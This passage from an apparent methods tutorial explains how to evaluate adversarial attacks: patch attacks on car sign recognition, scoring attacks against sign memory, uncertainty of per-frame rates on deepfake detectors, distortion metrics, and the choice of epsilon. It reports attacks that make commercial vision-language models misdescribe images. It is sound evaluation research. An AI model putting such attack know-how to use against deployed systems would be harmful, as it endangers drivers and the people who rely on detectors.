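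The team put printed patches on the signs to hide them from the cars. They reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and built each on two research models, because the cars' own software is secret. They tested 30 setups, driving past the sign three times in each at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. They counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

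| Attack | Success on other models, in the original paper | Setups that succeeded on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Overall | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful setups hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attack with the best published rate never worked, even though its inventors had reported success on a commercial car. The 51.6% and the 6.67% are not directly comparable because the original papers tested research models and averaged over frames, whereas Wang and colleagues tested products and counted whole drives past a sign.

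They then investigated why the attacks failed. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, even after 60 seconds, and dropped it only after passing its location. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary tracking keeps an object in memory for at most about three seconds.

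With such a memory, the car stores a sign after detecting it once, so an attacker has to succeed during the whole approach to hide a sign, but only once to make a false sign appear.

### Scoring an attack against a car that remembers

Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach into k segments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. If the approach is d metres long, the car drives at v metres per second and storing a sign takes t seconds, then k = d / (v × t). Let f₁ to fₖ be the attack's per-frame success rates in the segments. Hiding a sign requires success in every segment, so the rates multiply:

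hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

For a false sign, it is easier to calculate the chance that the attack fails everywhere and subtract it from 1:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ)

Researchers may have measured the rates over segments that differ in length from the memory segments. If there are s measured segments, the formulas raise each factor to the power k/s, so a measured segment twice as long as a memory segment counts twice.

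An average per-frame rate of 50% can then mean almost anything.

| Per-frame success | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% in one segment, 100% in the other | 0% | 100% |
| 50% in each of two segments | 25% | 75% |
| 50% in each of five segments | 3% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues used the formulas to re-score the three hiding attacks, this time with full access to the target model. They measured success on printed stop signs in 5-metre steps, starting from 30 metres away. The average per-frame success rate was 56.8% for RP2, 87.1% for SIB and 47.5% for FTE, but the re-scored rates were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. RP2 worked on nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but on only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would see the sign well.

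Re-scoring can also change how attacks rank. The hiding version of SIB was about three times as successful per frame as the appearing version, but after re-scoring, the appearing version reached 87.6% and the hiding version 45.1%. One design change raised an appearing attack's per-frame rate by 22% but its re-scored rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

### How far to trust the re-scored rates

The re-scored rates depend heavily on how long the car must see a sign to store it. Wang and colleagues know only that one second is enough, since they tested no shorter display. They therefore averaged over 20 values from 0.05 to 1 second and three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. The table below shows the scores for three storage distances, calculated from their measurements. Where a memory segment covers several measured segments, the score uses their mean rate, as Wang and colleagues do. At 35 miles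 per hour, the three distances correspond to about 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second.

| Attack | Per-frame average | Published re-scored rate | Stored within 5 m | Within 10 m | Within 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 11.5% | 22.3% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 22.2% |

SIB is clearly the strongest under every assumption, and every score is below the per-frame average. But 6.6% and 5.2% don't measure the chance of hiding a sign from any actual car.

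Multiplying the rates also assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. The same patch, light and camera affect the whole approach, so successes are probably positively correlated. This would raise the true rate for hiding attacks, at most to the lowest rate in any segment. With 5-metre segments, that limit is 10.0% for RP2, 56.6% for SIB and 3.1% for FTE. For appearing attacks, positive correlation lowers the rate, but never below the highest rate in any segment. The formula also simplifies by treating the share of fooled frames in a segment as the chance that the car stores nothing there. Wang and colleagues call the formulas surrogates, meant for researchers who have no fleet of cars to test.

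The car tests only partly support memory as the explanation. On six research models that the attacks had not been built for, re-scoring lowered the average success rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, close to the 6.67% on the cars. But all six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car without a memory, and the car on which two attacks worked has one. Some of the attacks must have failed because they didn't carry over to the cars' software.

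Three runs per setup are also few. Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate the statistical uncertainty of a setup in which every run had the same result, but an exact binomial calculation works in such cases if the runs are independent. At one-sided 95% confidence, zero successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. More runs would have been difficult, because three per setup already took over two hours per car and the light changes during the day.

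The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is closer to a maximum than a minimum, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

A later study fits the prediction that false signs are the easier goal. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its attack made two commercial cars detect false signs in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The team cleared each car's memory between runs, since otherwise one success could have been counted several times.

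### How uncertain a per-frame rate is

Hussain and colleagues attacked 29,764 frames per manipulation method, but these frames come from just 70 videos. A second frame from the same video adds little information if the attack nearly always has the same result on both. In that case, the 95% margin of error for a success rate of 85% would be larger than the 0.4 percentage points expected for independent frames.

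Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per video, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a video. The denominator is called the design effect. If ρ is 0, results from the same video are no more alike than results from different videos, and if it is 1, the attack succeeds on either all the frames of a video or none.

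Hussain and colleagues don't report results by video, so ρ is unknown. With about 425 frames per video and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 424 × 0.5 = 213, and the 29,764 frames provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. The margin of error is then almost 15 times what it would be if all the frames were independent.

| Assumed ρ | Effective frames | 95% margin for a rate of 85% |
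|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,764 | ± 0.4 points |
| 0.1 | About 690 | ± 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | About 140 | ± 5.9 points |
| 1 | 70 | ± 8.4 points |

This can change the conclusions a reader draws from a table. The black-box attack fooled MesoNet on 84.08% of the uncompressed Face2Face frames and 85.98% of the NeuralTextures frames. If all the frames were independent, the 1.9-point difference would have a margin of error of 0.6 points, and a reader could conclude that the attack worked better on NeuralTextures. With a ρ of 0.5, and treating the two sets of videos as unrelated, the margin is 8.4 points, which is too wide to support that conclusion.

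Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which compares language models on 12,032 questions in 14 categories, a correlation of 0.0002 produced a design effect of 1.19. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could make the standard error of a language model's score up to three times as large. The standard error can easily grow by more in video evaluations, because each video has hundreds of frames.

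More frames from the same videos add little information. With a ρ of 0.5, ten frames from each of the 70 videos give as much information as 127 independent frames, compared with 140 for all 425 frames from each. An evaluator with limited compute should therefore attack a few frames in many videos, unless the any-frame rule or a tracker makes the result depend on every frame. For planning the number of videos, *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides approximate sample sizes for grouped data, based on a small pilot study.

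The simplest way to get a margin of error without guessing ρ is to resample whole videos, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws 70 videos at random from the original 70 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every frame of each video drawn. The evaluator then calculates the success rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) used the same method for groups of related test questions, but with only 100 repetitions, which leaves two or three results beyond each end of the range.

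Sometimes the video is too small a unit for resampling. FaceForensics++ contains four fakes of each source video, one per manipulation method. An evaluator who averages over the methods or compares them should resample all the fakes from one source together.

The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few videos or when nearly all the results are the same. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas for margins of error with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 70 videos is well short of that. If an attack fooled the detector on every frame of all 70, every resample would also give 100%, and the margin of error would appear to be zero. If we count videos instead, 70 successes out of 70 are compatible with a true rate as low as 95.8%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

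Counting videos from the start, as Neekhara and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem. It also makes the real sample size clear. They had 30,300 frames but only 200 videos, so a success rate of 72.5% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Their table also lists a rate of 72.0% against the same detector, a difference of one video.

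## Measuring distortion and averaging it

Success rate measures how often an attack works, and distortion measures how much it changes the input. The usual measure of distortion, mean L-infinity distortion, is the largest change to any pixel in each frame, averaged over the frames. Because it uses only the maximum from each frame and then averages, it doesn't show how many pixels changed or how much distortion varied from frame to frame.

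### One pixel or the whole image

As the four-pixel example showed, L-infinity distortion is the same whether an attack changes one pixel value by 8 levels or all of them. The L2 norm separates the two cases, and so does the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which uses a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). With pixel values from 0 to 1, the formula is:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared changes in pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every pixel value changes by ε, the MSE is ε² and the PSNR is −20 × log₁₀(ε), whatever the size of the image. The table below is for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, which has 120,000 pixel values.

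| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value by 8 levels | 0.031 | 0.031 | 80.9 dB |
| Every value by 1 level | 0.004 | 1.36 | 48.1 dB |
| Every value by 8 levels | 0.031 | 10.9 | 30.1 dB |
| Every value by 16 levels | 0.063 | 21.7 | 24.0 dB |

The last three rows also show the lowest PSNR possible for their budgets. For example, a perturbation within 8/255 changes the image most when it moves every value by the full 8 levels, which gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB.

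Anyone who knows the number of pixel values can convert L2 into PSNR, so reporting both adds no information. For the same change per value, however, the L2 norm grows with image size while PSNR stays constant. If every value moves by 8 levels in an image of 400 by 400 pixels, the L2 norm is 21.7, twice that of a 200 by 200 image, but the PSNR is 30.1 dB for both.

When an attack alters only part of a frame, as attacks on deepfake detectors do, PSNR depends on the area over which it is measured. Suppose the face crop measures 200 by 200 pixels and the frame 1280 by 720. Changing every value in the crop by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB over the crop but 43.7 dB over the frame, because the unchanged background lowers the average error. The L-infinity and L2 distortions are the same over both areas. A PSNR for a partial change therefore means little unless the evaluator states the area it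 covers.

Averaging over frames causes a similar problem. If one attack changes 100 frames by 8 levels, and another changes 50 frames by 16 levels and the other 50 not at all, both have a mean of 8 levels. Under a budget of 10 levels, every frame from the first attack would be acceptable, but half the frames from the second would not. Reporting the median and maximum as well as the mean would reveal the difference.

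### The distortion columns in the running example

Hussain and colleagues' mean distortions are easier to interpret in levels out of 255, because each step of the attack moves a pixel value by one level. A frame has so many pixel values that, in nearly every attack, some move in the same direction at every step. A frame's distortion in levels is therefore roughly the number of steps the attack took, up to the cap of 16.

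| Attack | XceptionNet | In levels | MesoNet | In levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 1.8 |
| White-box built to survive compression | 0.013 | 3.3 | 0.025 | 6.4 |
| Black-box | 0.045 | 11.5 | 0.063 | 16.1 |
| Black-box built to survive compression | 0.047 | 12.0 | 0.053 | 13.5 |

The white-box figure for XceptionNet is about one step, the smallest change the attack can make. Allowing for rounding, at least three-quarters of the frames that needed an attack must have changed label after a single step. The figure doesn't show whether these frames needed the full step or would have changed label after a far smaller change. A smaller step size would not help much, because pixel values in an image stored with 256 levels cannot change by less than one level. To compare attacks when distortion is already at this minimum, an evaluator needs another measure, such as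 L2 or the share of pixels altered.

Frames that the detector missed before the attack can pull the mean distortion below the floor. The white-box loss is zero for a frame the detector already labels Real, so the attack has no gradient to follow and leaves the frame unchanged. MesoNet misses 18.76% of the FaceSwap frames without an attack. If the FaceSwap mean of 0.009 includes these frames as zeros, the mean over the frames the attack changed is 0.011, or 2.8 levels instead of 2.3.

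The black-box mean of 0.063 for MesoNet equals the cap of 16/255. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (2021), the journal version of the study, gives the mean to four decimal places for three of the four manipulation methods. All three means are 0.0627, and 16/255 is 0.06275, so nearly every frame must have reached the cap. For the roughly 14% of frames on which the attack failed, we can conclude only that 16 levels were not enough for this attack. Statisticians call such data censored. With a cap of 32/255, the mean would probably have been higher for the same detector.

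This result is hard to reconcile with an attack that stops at the first success. MesoNet already labels between 11% and 23% of the frames Real for these three methods. If the average included those frames with zero distortion, the FaceSwap figure could not exceed 0.051. Either the average excludes them, or the black-box attack altered them anyway.

The floor and the cap also limit comparisons between attacks. Any frame that an attack changes has a distortion between 1 and 16 levels, so the ratio between two such frames can be at most 16, even if one attack's task is much harder than the other's. For XceptionNet, the black-box mean is about 11 times the white-box mean.

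Most of the 11.5 levels in the black-box figure reflect the attacker's poor estimate of the gradient rather than how much change the detector can withstand, since the white-box attack fooled XceptionNet on nearly every frame with about one level. Poor gradient estimates probably also explain why, on MesoNet, the black-box attack built to survive compression caused less distortion than the basic one despite its harder goal. The compression-resistant attack used 80 samples to estimate each gradient, compared with 20 for the basic attack. Dividing the average number of queries per frame (2,153 and 985) by these sample sizes suggests that it took about 27 steps per frame instead of 49.

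Distortion can also explain part of a difference in success rates. On compressed video, the basic white-box attack fooled XceptionNet on 58.46% of frames and the version built to survive compression on 98.23%, a gap of almost 40 points. But the second attack made changes about three times as large, so Hussain and colleagues compared the two at the same distortion, 0.008, or two levels. The rates were then 74.69% and 84.96%, a gap of about 10 points, so most of the original gap came from the size of the changes rather than the method of choosing them. They don't name the detector for this comparison, but the success rates on uncompressed video match those for XceptionNet.

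For the detector that reads seven frames at once, the white-box attack had a mean distortion of 0.037, or 9.4 levels, well above the means for the single-frame detectors. The other three attacks on it had means of 0.059, 0.061 and 0.062. These are so close to the cap that their order is almost no evidence of which attack needed the largest change.

### Checking the limit on the finished images

The update formula that Hussain and colleagues printed limits each step instead of the total change. The journal version repeats the formula, and so do Neekhara and colleagues. In the running example, the means at the cap suggest that the code did limit the total, since otherwise the means for three sets of videos would all have equaled 16/255 by coincidence. But a mean can't show that every frame was within the limit, because frames below it can offset frames above it. To check every frame, the evaluator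 has to reload the finished images, subtract the originals and report the largest change.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured distortion in the stored files of 120,000 altered images. They had attacked the confidence scores of models that answer questions about pictures, while keeping the answers unchanged. Their code limited the total change to 8/255 at every step and kept pixel values between 0 and 1. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the largest change was always exactly 8/255 (about 0.0314), and the mean ranged from 0.0298 to 0.0308.

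We can learn little about the models from mean distortions this close to the budget. The attack continued after its first success and kept the version of the image with the largest effect, so it used nearly all the distortion available. For an attack like this, the evaluator can report the budget and the maximum distortion, since the mean adds almost no information.

A distortion column sometimes gives only the budget, which is the maximum distortion allowed. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* also tests universal perturbations, in which one pattern works on every frame. The L-infinity column for these attacks gives 0.156 for all four detectors, which is the budget of 40/255. The corresponding columns for attacks tailored to each frame give measured means between 0.005 and 0.018, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

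### Averaging only the successes

Many evaluators average the distortion over successful attacks only, because a failed attack has not produced an adversarial example. This can make a worse attack look better. Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks against a detector, each on 100 frames, 60 easy and 40 hard.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion on the 60 easy frames | 0.004 | 0.006 |
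| Distortion on the 40 hard frames | 0.030 | Fails |
| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Mean over successes | 0.0144 | 0.006 |
| Median, counting failures as infinite | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Attack B has the lower mean even though it does worse on every frame. It needs a larger change on the easy frames, and it fails on the hard frames, which are then left out of its mean. The median in the last row ranks the attacks correctly because a failure counts as worse than any success.

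The same bias can make a well-defended model look fragile. Suppose an attack fools an ordinary model on all 100 frames with a mean distortion of 0.010, but fools a defended model on only the 10 easiest frames, with a mean of 0.005. Because each mean covers only the successful attacks, the defended model appears easier to fool.

Wei, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, noticed that earlier papers on attacking video classifiers, including some of their own, had averaged over successes only. They included every test video because failed attacks also alter the video and use queries. Averaging over all videos removes the bias toward easy ones, but it can still misrank attacks, because a failed attack may leave only a small change. If attack B stopped on each hard frame at a distortion of 0.010, its mean over all frames would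 be 0.0076, still well below A's.

Counting failures as infinite avoids this, but when an attack fails on more than half the frames, the median is infinite and the evaluator can report only that it exceeds the budget. The median also doesn't measure how well the attack does on the harder half of the frames. An attack that matched A on the easy frames and failed on all the hard ones would have the same median of 0.004. The success rate would distinguish the two attacks, and so would the 90th percentile, which is 0.030 for A and infinite for the other attack.

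Carlini and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a measure that suits the attack. An attack with no limit on distortion should eventually succeed on every input, and if its success rate is below 100%, something is wrong with the attack. For these attacks, they recommend reporting the mean or median distortion instead of a success rate. The alternative is to set and report a distortion threshold, and count any adversarial example beyond it as a failure. With a threshold of 0.005, A would have a success rate of 60% and B would have 0%.

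### Errors in the measurement

Even a well-chosen average is wrong if the evaluator measures the change in the wrong units or at the wrong point in the process.

| Source of error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | Distortions above 1 |
| Values normalised for the network | Distortion in the saved files differs from the reported figure by a constant factor |
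| Rounding to 8 bits | Some altered files are identical to the originals, or exceed the budget slightly |
| Resizing | Distortion above zero when the attack is switched off |
| Lossy compression | Distortion above zero when the attack is switched off |

Normalisation is the easiest of these to miss, because the numbers still look plausible. Many networks expect shifted and rescaled pixel values, for example with 0.5 subtracted and the result divided by 0.5, so that they run from −1 to 1. A change of 8/255 in the image then becomes 16/255 in the network's input. Measuring distortion on the normalised input therefore gives twice the true figure, and applying a budget of 8/255 to that input allows a change of only 4/255 in the image. If the colour channels are divided by different numbers, the factor differs between channels.

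Rounding can erase small perturbations because attacks usually work with decimal values, while image files store whole levels. If an attack moves a pixel value from 120 to 120.4, the file still contains 120. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stored 120,000 images, and rounding completely removed the perturbations in 7,042 of them. In another 328 cases, the attack had found no usable change. They excluded both groups from their mean distortions and report that counting them as zeros would have lowered each mean by 0.001 to 0.003. An evaluator who tested the decimal versions could have counted some of the 7,042 as successes even though the stored files were identical to the originals.

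Rounding can also push a change over the limit. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a pixel value that moves by the full amount rounds to a change of 8 levels, or 0.0314. Setting the budget to a whole number of 255ths avoids this.

Deepfake detectors crop the face and scale it to a fixed size. If an evaluator attacks the resized face and scales it back into the frame, the measured distortion includes blur from the resizing. For example, shrinking an image to half its width can turn a black pixel and the white one next to it into one grey pixel, and enlarging the image again gives two grey pixels. Each has changed by about 128 levels, a distortion of 0.5, without any attack.

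Hussain and colleagues avoided it by computing the gradient through the resizing step, so that their attack altered the face crop at its original resolution. For the universal perturbations, they resized only the perturbation and then added it to the unscaled face. They used bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring values, so the resized perturbation can't exceed the original limit. But it can fall well below that limit, since neighbouring changes of +8 and −8 can average to zero.

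Hussain and colleagues give success rates for both uncompressed and JPEG-compressed frames, but only one distortion figure for each attack. The white-box mean of 0.004 almost certainly describes the uncompressed frames, because JPEG compression alone would change some pixel value by more than one level in nearly any frame. The distortion of the compressed videos is therefore unknown. An evaluator can separate the effect of the attack from that of compression by compressing the original video in the same way and comparing it with the compressed adversarial version.

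### Measures for video

A per-frame measure treats a video as a stack of unrelated images. Wei and colleagues use mean absolute perturbation (MAP), which describes the typical change instead of the largest one:

MAP = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_M|) / M

M is the number of frames. The paper describes rᵢ as the perturbation of frame i and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 255, so |rᵢ| is presumably the average absolute change to that frame's pixel values. MAP distinguishes one altered pixel from a fully altered frame, but an unchanged background makes the distortion look smaller, as it does with PSNR. In the earlier example of a face crop in a larger frame, a change of 8 levels across the crop gives a MAP of 0.35.

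MAP also ignores the order of the frames, so it can't detect flicker. For this, Segalis and Galili (2020), in *OGAN*, measured the differences between consecutive frames:

E = γ × √( (‖y₂ − y₁‖² + … + ‖yₙ − yₙ₋₁‖²) / (d × (n − 1)) )

Here yᵢ is frame i, n is the number of frames, d is the number of pixels in a frame, and γ is a scaling constant, which they set to 1,000. Because any moving scene has differences between frames, they also compared the score with that of the unattacked video:

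S = E(attacked) / E(unattacked) − 1

They used these measures for a different kind of attack, which alters a genuine video by at most 2/255 so that face-swapping software produces an unsteady face from it. They measured the software's output, not the altered source video. When the software's training data included the altered frames, their attack increased differences between frames by 6.1% (S = 0.061), and an earlier attack increased them by 1.9% (S = 0.019).

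The same calculation works for an adversarial video, and also for the perturbation alone, by subtracting each frame's perturbation from the next one's. The table below shows the result, as a root mean square in levels, for three perturbations of a grey-scale video. The other two measures have the same values for all three.

| Change to every pixel | Mean L-infinity | MAP | Change between frames |
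|---|---|---|---|
| +8 in every frame | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| +8 or −8 at random in each frame | 8 | 8 | 11.3 |
| +8 and −8 in alternate frames | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The first perturbation makes the whole video slightly brighter, while the third makes it flicker. Measuring differences between consecutive frames also helps detect an attack concentrated in a few frames. Changing every pixel by 30 levels in one frame in the middle of a 30-frame clip gives a mean L-infinity distortion of 1 level and a MAP of 1, the same as adding 1 level to every pixel in every frame. But the root mean square change between consecutive frames is 7.9 levels for the single-frame attack and zero for the uniform one.

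The relative score S depends on the scene as well as on the attack. Suppose consecutive frames of the original differ by 10 levels (root mean square) and the perturbation flickers by 16, independently of the motion. The combined difference is √(10² + 16²), or 18.9 levels, which gives an S of 0.89. In a scene with less motion, where consecutive frames differ by 2 levels, the same perturbation gives an S of 7.1. The score for the perturbation alone is 16 in both cases, so it is better for comparing attacks on different videos.

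Hussain and colleagues report no measure of this kind, although their attack on single-frame detectors is likely to cause flicker. It computes the perturbation for each frame separately, and no term in the loss keeps the perturbation similar from one frame to the next. With a cap of 16/255 in each frame, the change to a given pixel can differ by up to 32/255 between consecutive frames. Even for the white-box attack, which typically changes pixel values by one level, the root mean square difference between the perturbations in consecutive frames would be about 1.4 levels if their directions were independent.

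## Choosing epsilon

The same attack on the same model can look weak or strong depending on epsilon, the size of the change the evaluator allows. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to make commercial AI models describe them as showing something else. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the attack succeeded on 20% of images with an epsilon of 4/255, 51% with 8/255 and 64% with 16/255. Choosing an epsilon is partly a judgement about which changes should count as small.

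### Where the usual values come from

Most papers take epsilon from earlier papers on the same dataset. The usual value is 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST in 2014, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised the current values for both datasets. Madry and colleagues trained networks to withstand attacks and invited other researchers to attack the networks within those limits, so anyone who wanted comparable results had to use the same values.

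A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is 76.5 levels out of 255, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 value. MNIST images can tolerate a larger budget because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, whereas photographs have many values in between. If no value changes by more than 0.3, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white pixels stay at or above 0.7, so thresholding at 0.5 recovers most of the digit.

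For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the early value was 16/255. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2/255 to 128/255, then kept to 16/255 or less. They chose this limit because they judged by eye that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and because attacks within it already caused many errors. A competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference set limits between 4/255 and 16/255. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still used images from that competition, with 16/255 as their main budget.

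Researchers who build defences for ImageNet models mostly use smaller values. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reported results at 2/255 and 4/255, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that most ImageNet models would score close to zero at 16/255, which would make them hard to compare.

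Deepfake researchers adopted the larger value from earlier work. Hussain and colleagues set epsilon to 16/255 without deriving it from the videos or from a test with viewers. Neekhara and colleagues then limited L-infinity distortion "following past work", meaning that study. The later journal paper raised the limit to 40/255 for universal perturbations.

The simplest explanation for that increase is that a pattern shared by many videos needs larger pixel changes to work. A fixed pattern does flicker less than one that changes with every frame, and Neekhara and colleagues also penalised the L2 size of their universal perturbations to make them less visible. But visibility can't explain the higher limit, because a change of 40 levels is no harder to see when many videos share it.

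The table below compares the common values of epsilon. The third column gives the lowest PSNR an attack can cause within the budget. The last column shows how much of the contrast between black and white remains if the attack lightens every black pixel and darkens every white one by epsilon.

| Epsilon | Where it is common | Lowest PSNR | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | ImageNet defences | 36.1 dB | 97% |
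| 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 30.1 dB | 94% |
| 16/255 | Early ImageNet attacks, deepfakes | 24.0 dB | 87% |
| 40/255 | Universal perturbations on deepfakes | 16.1 dB | 69% |
| 0.3 | MNIST | 10.5 dB | 40% |

### What convention can justify

Robust accuracy at 8/255 and robust accuracy at 4/255 are different quantities, so anyone comparing a new defence with published ones has to use the published budget. This is a good reason to follow convention, but it justifies the value only for comparisons on that dataset.

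The same epsilon is often reused for other datasets. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) used 8/255 by default for CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 (photographs from 100 of the ImageNet classes) and two sets of medical images of tissue. *SORA* notes that the classes in the medical sets lie closer together than those in CIFAR-10. A change of 8/255 therefore covers more of the distance between classes, making the test harder. The paper's method kept 35.54% robust accuracy on one medical set and 18.56% on ImageNet-100. A hospital can't use these figures to judge whether its classifier is safer than a photo service's, since nobody has shown that 8/255 is a realistic limit for either.

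Repeated use can also lead researchers to describe a conventional epsilon as imperceptible without evidence from studies of human vision. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes 8/255 as the "well established" imperceptible value for CIFAR-10. The two papers it cites in support are about attacks and model robustness, and neither is a study of human vision.

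### The smallest change an image can hold

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of the image file, which is a more principled basis for choosing epsilon. A file with 256 levels discards any difference smaller than one level, so a classifier shouldn't respond to such differences either. In their best-known example, changing each pixel value by about one level made a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

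This argument sets a lower limit of 1/255 for stored images, and a budget that small is often enough to defeat an undefended model. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked a network that recognised 200 kinds of bird. At 1/255, its accuracy fell from 73.72% on clean images to 0.15%. Choosing between 4/255 and 8/255 makes no difference for a model like this one, because it has already failed at 1/255. The choice matters when a defence works at small budgets but fails at larger ones.

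The lower limit also depends on the medium. A laser printer prints black dots and imitates grey by spacing them, so it can't reproduce a change of one level in a small area. For a printed attack, the smallest change that survives printing is much larger than 1/255.

Precision gives no upper limit, however. For that, most researchers appeal to what people can see.

### Estimating visible change with SSIM and LPIPS

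Two images with the same L-infinity distortion can look very different, so researchers also use measures that try to approximate human perception. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares an original and an altered image in small windows and averages the results. For each window, it uses the mean brightness of the two versions (m₁ and m₂), their variances (v₁ and v₂) and their covariance (c), which shows how closely the patterns match:

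SSIM = ((2m₁m₂ + C₁) × (2c + C₂)) / ((m₁² + m₂² + C₁) × (v₁ + v₂ + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean less similarity.

Unlike epsilon, SSIM depends on the texture underneath the noise. Suppose an attack moves every value in a window up or down by 8 levels, and the changes leave the average brightness the same and are uncorrelated with the image. The noise has a variance of about 0.00098, and the formula reduces to (2v + C₂) / (2v + 0.00098 + C₂), where v is the variance of the original window. SSIM falls to 0.53 in a patch of clear sky with a variance of 0.0001, but only to 0.99 in foliage with a variance of 0.04. People also notice noise more easily on smooth surfaces.

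Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a neural network instead of a fixed formula. A program feeds both images into a network trained to recognise objects and records the responses at several layers. It scales the responses, subtracts one image's from the other's, squares the differences and combines them into one number. Researchers fitted the weights for this combination to human judgements about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference. A weakness of using LPIPS to measure attacks is that an attack may also disturb the LPIPS network, and the score would then reflect more than what a person sees.

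*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) calculates both measures for a benchmark of attacked images. The benchmark starts with 24,000 real and AI-generated images, cropped to 256 by 256 pixels. Each attack targets a group of seven detectors at once, so that the attacked images would also fool detectors outside the group. Three attack methods, each run at three budgets, produce 216,000 images in total. The last two columns below show the AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, of two detectors outside the group.

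| Epsilon | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM | AUROC of DDA | AUROC of a DINOv2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

DDA already does little better than guessing at 8/255, where the measured distortion is lowest. LPIPS also varies widely between images at the same epsilon. At 8/255 its standard deviation is 0.07, nearly as large as the mean, so the same epsilon changes some images slightly and others considerably.

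Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. They argue that LPIPS and SSIM measure the distance between images, so a low LPIPS shows low measured distortion but doesn't show that people can't see the change. They describe the structural changes at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable. They leave the question of visibility to tests with people, a more careful position than most papers take.

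They also measured the effect of random noise within the same limits, a check that any evaluator can copy. With a large enough budget, even random noise can damage a classifier, so the failures reveal little about adversarial attacks. The noise reduced the detectors' AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%, while the attacks reduced it by 64.8% to 86.8%. Even at 32/255, therefore, most of the damage came from the choice of perturbation rather than its size.

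### What people notice

Two recent studies asked people to pick out altered photographs and got very different results at 8/255.

| | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
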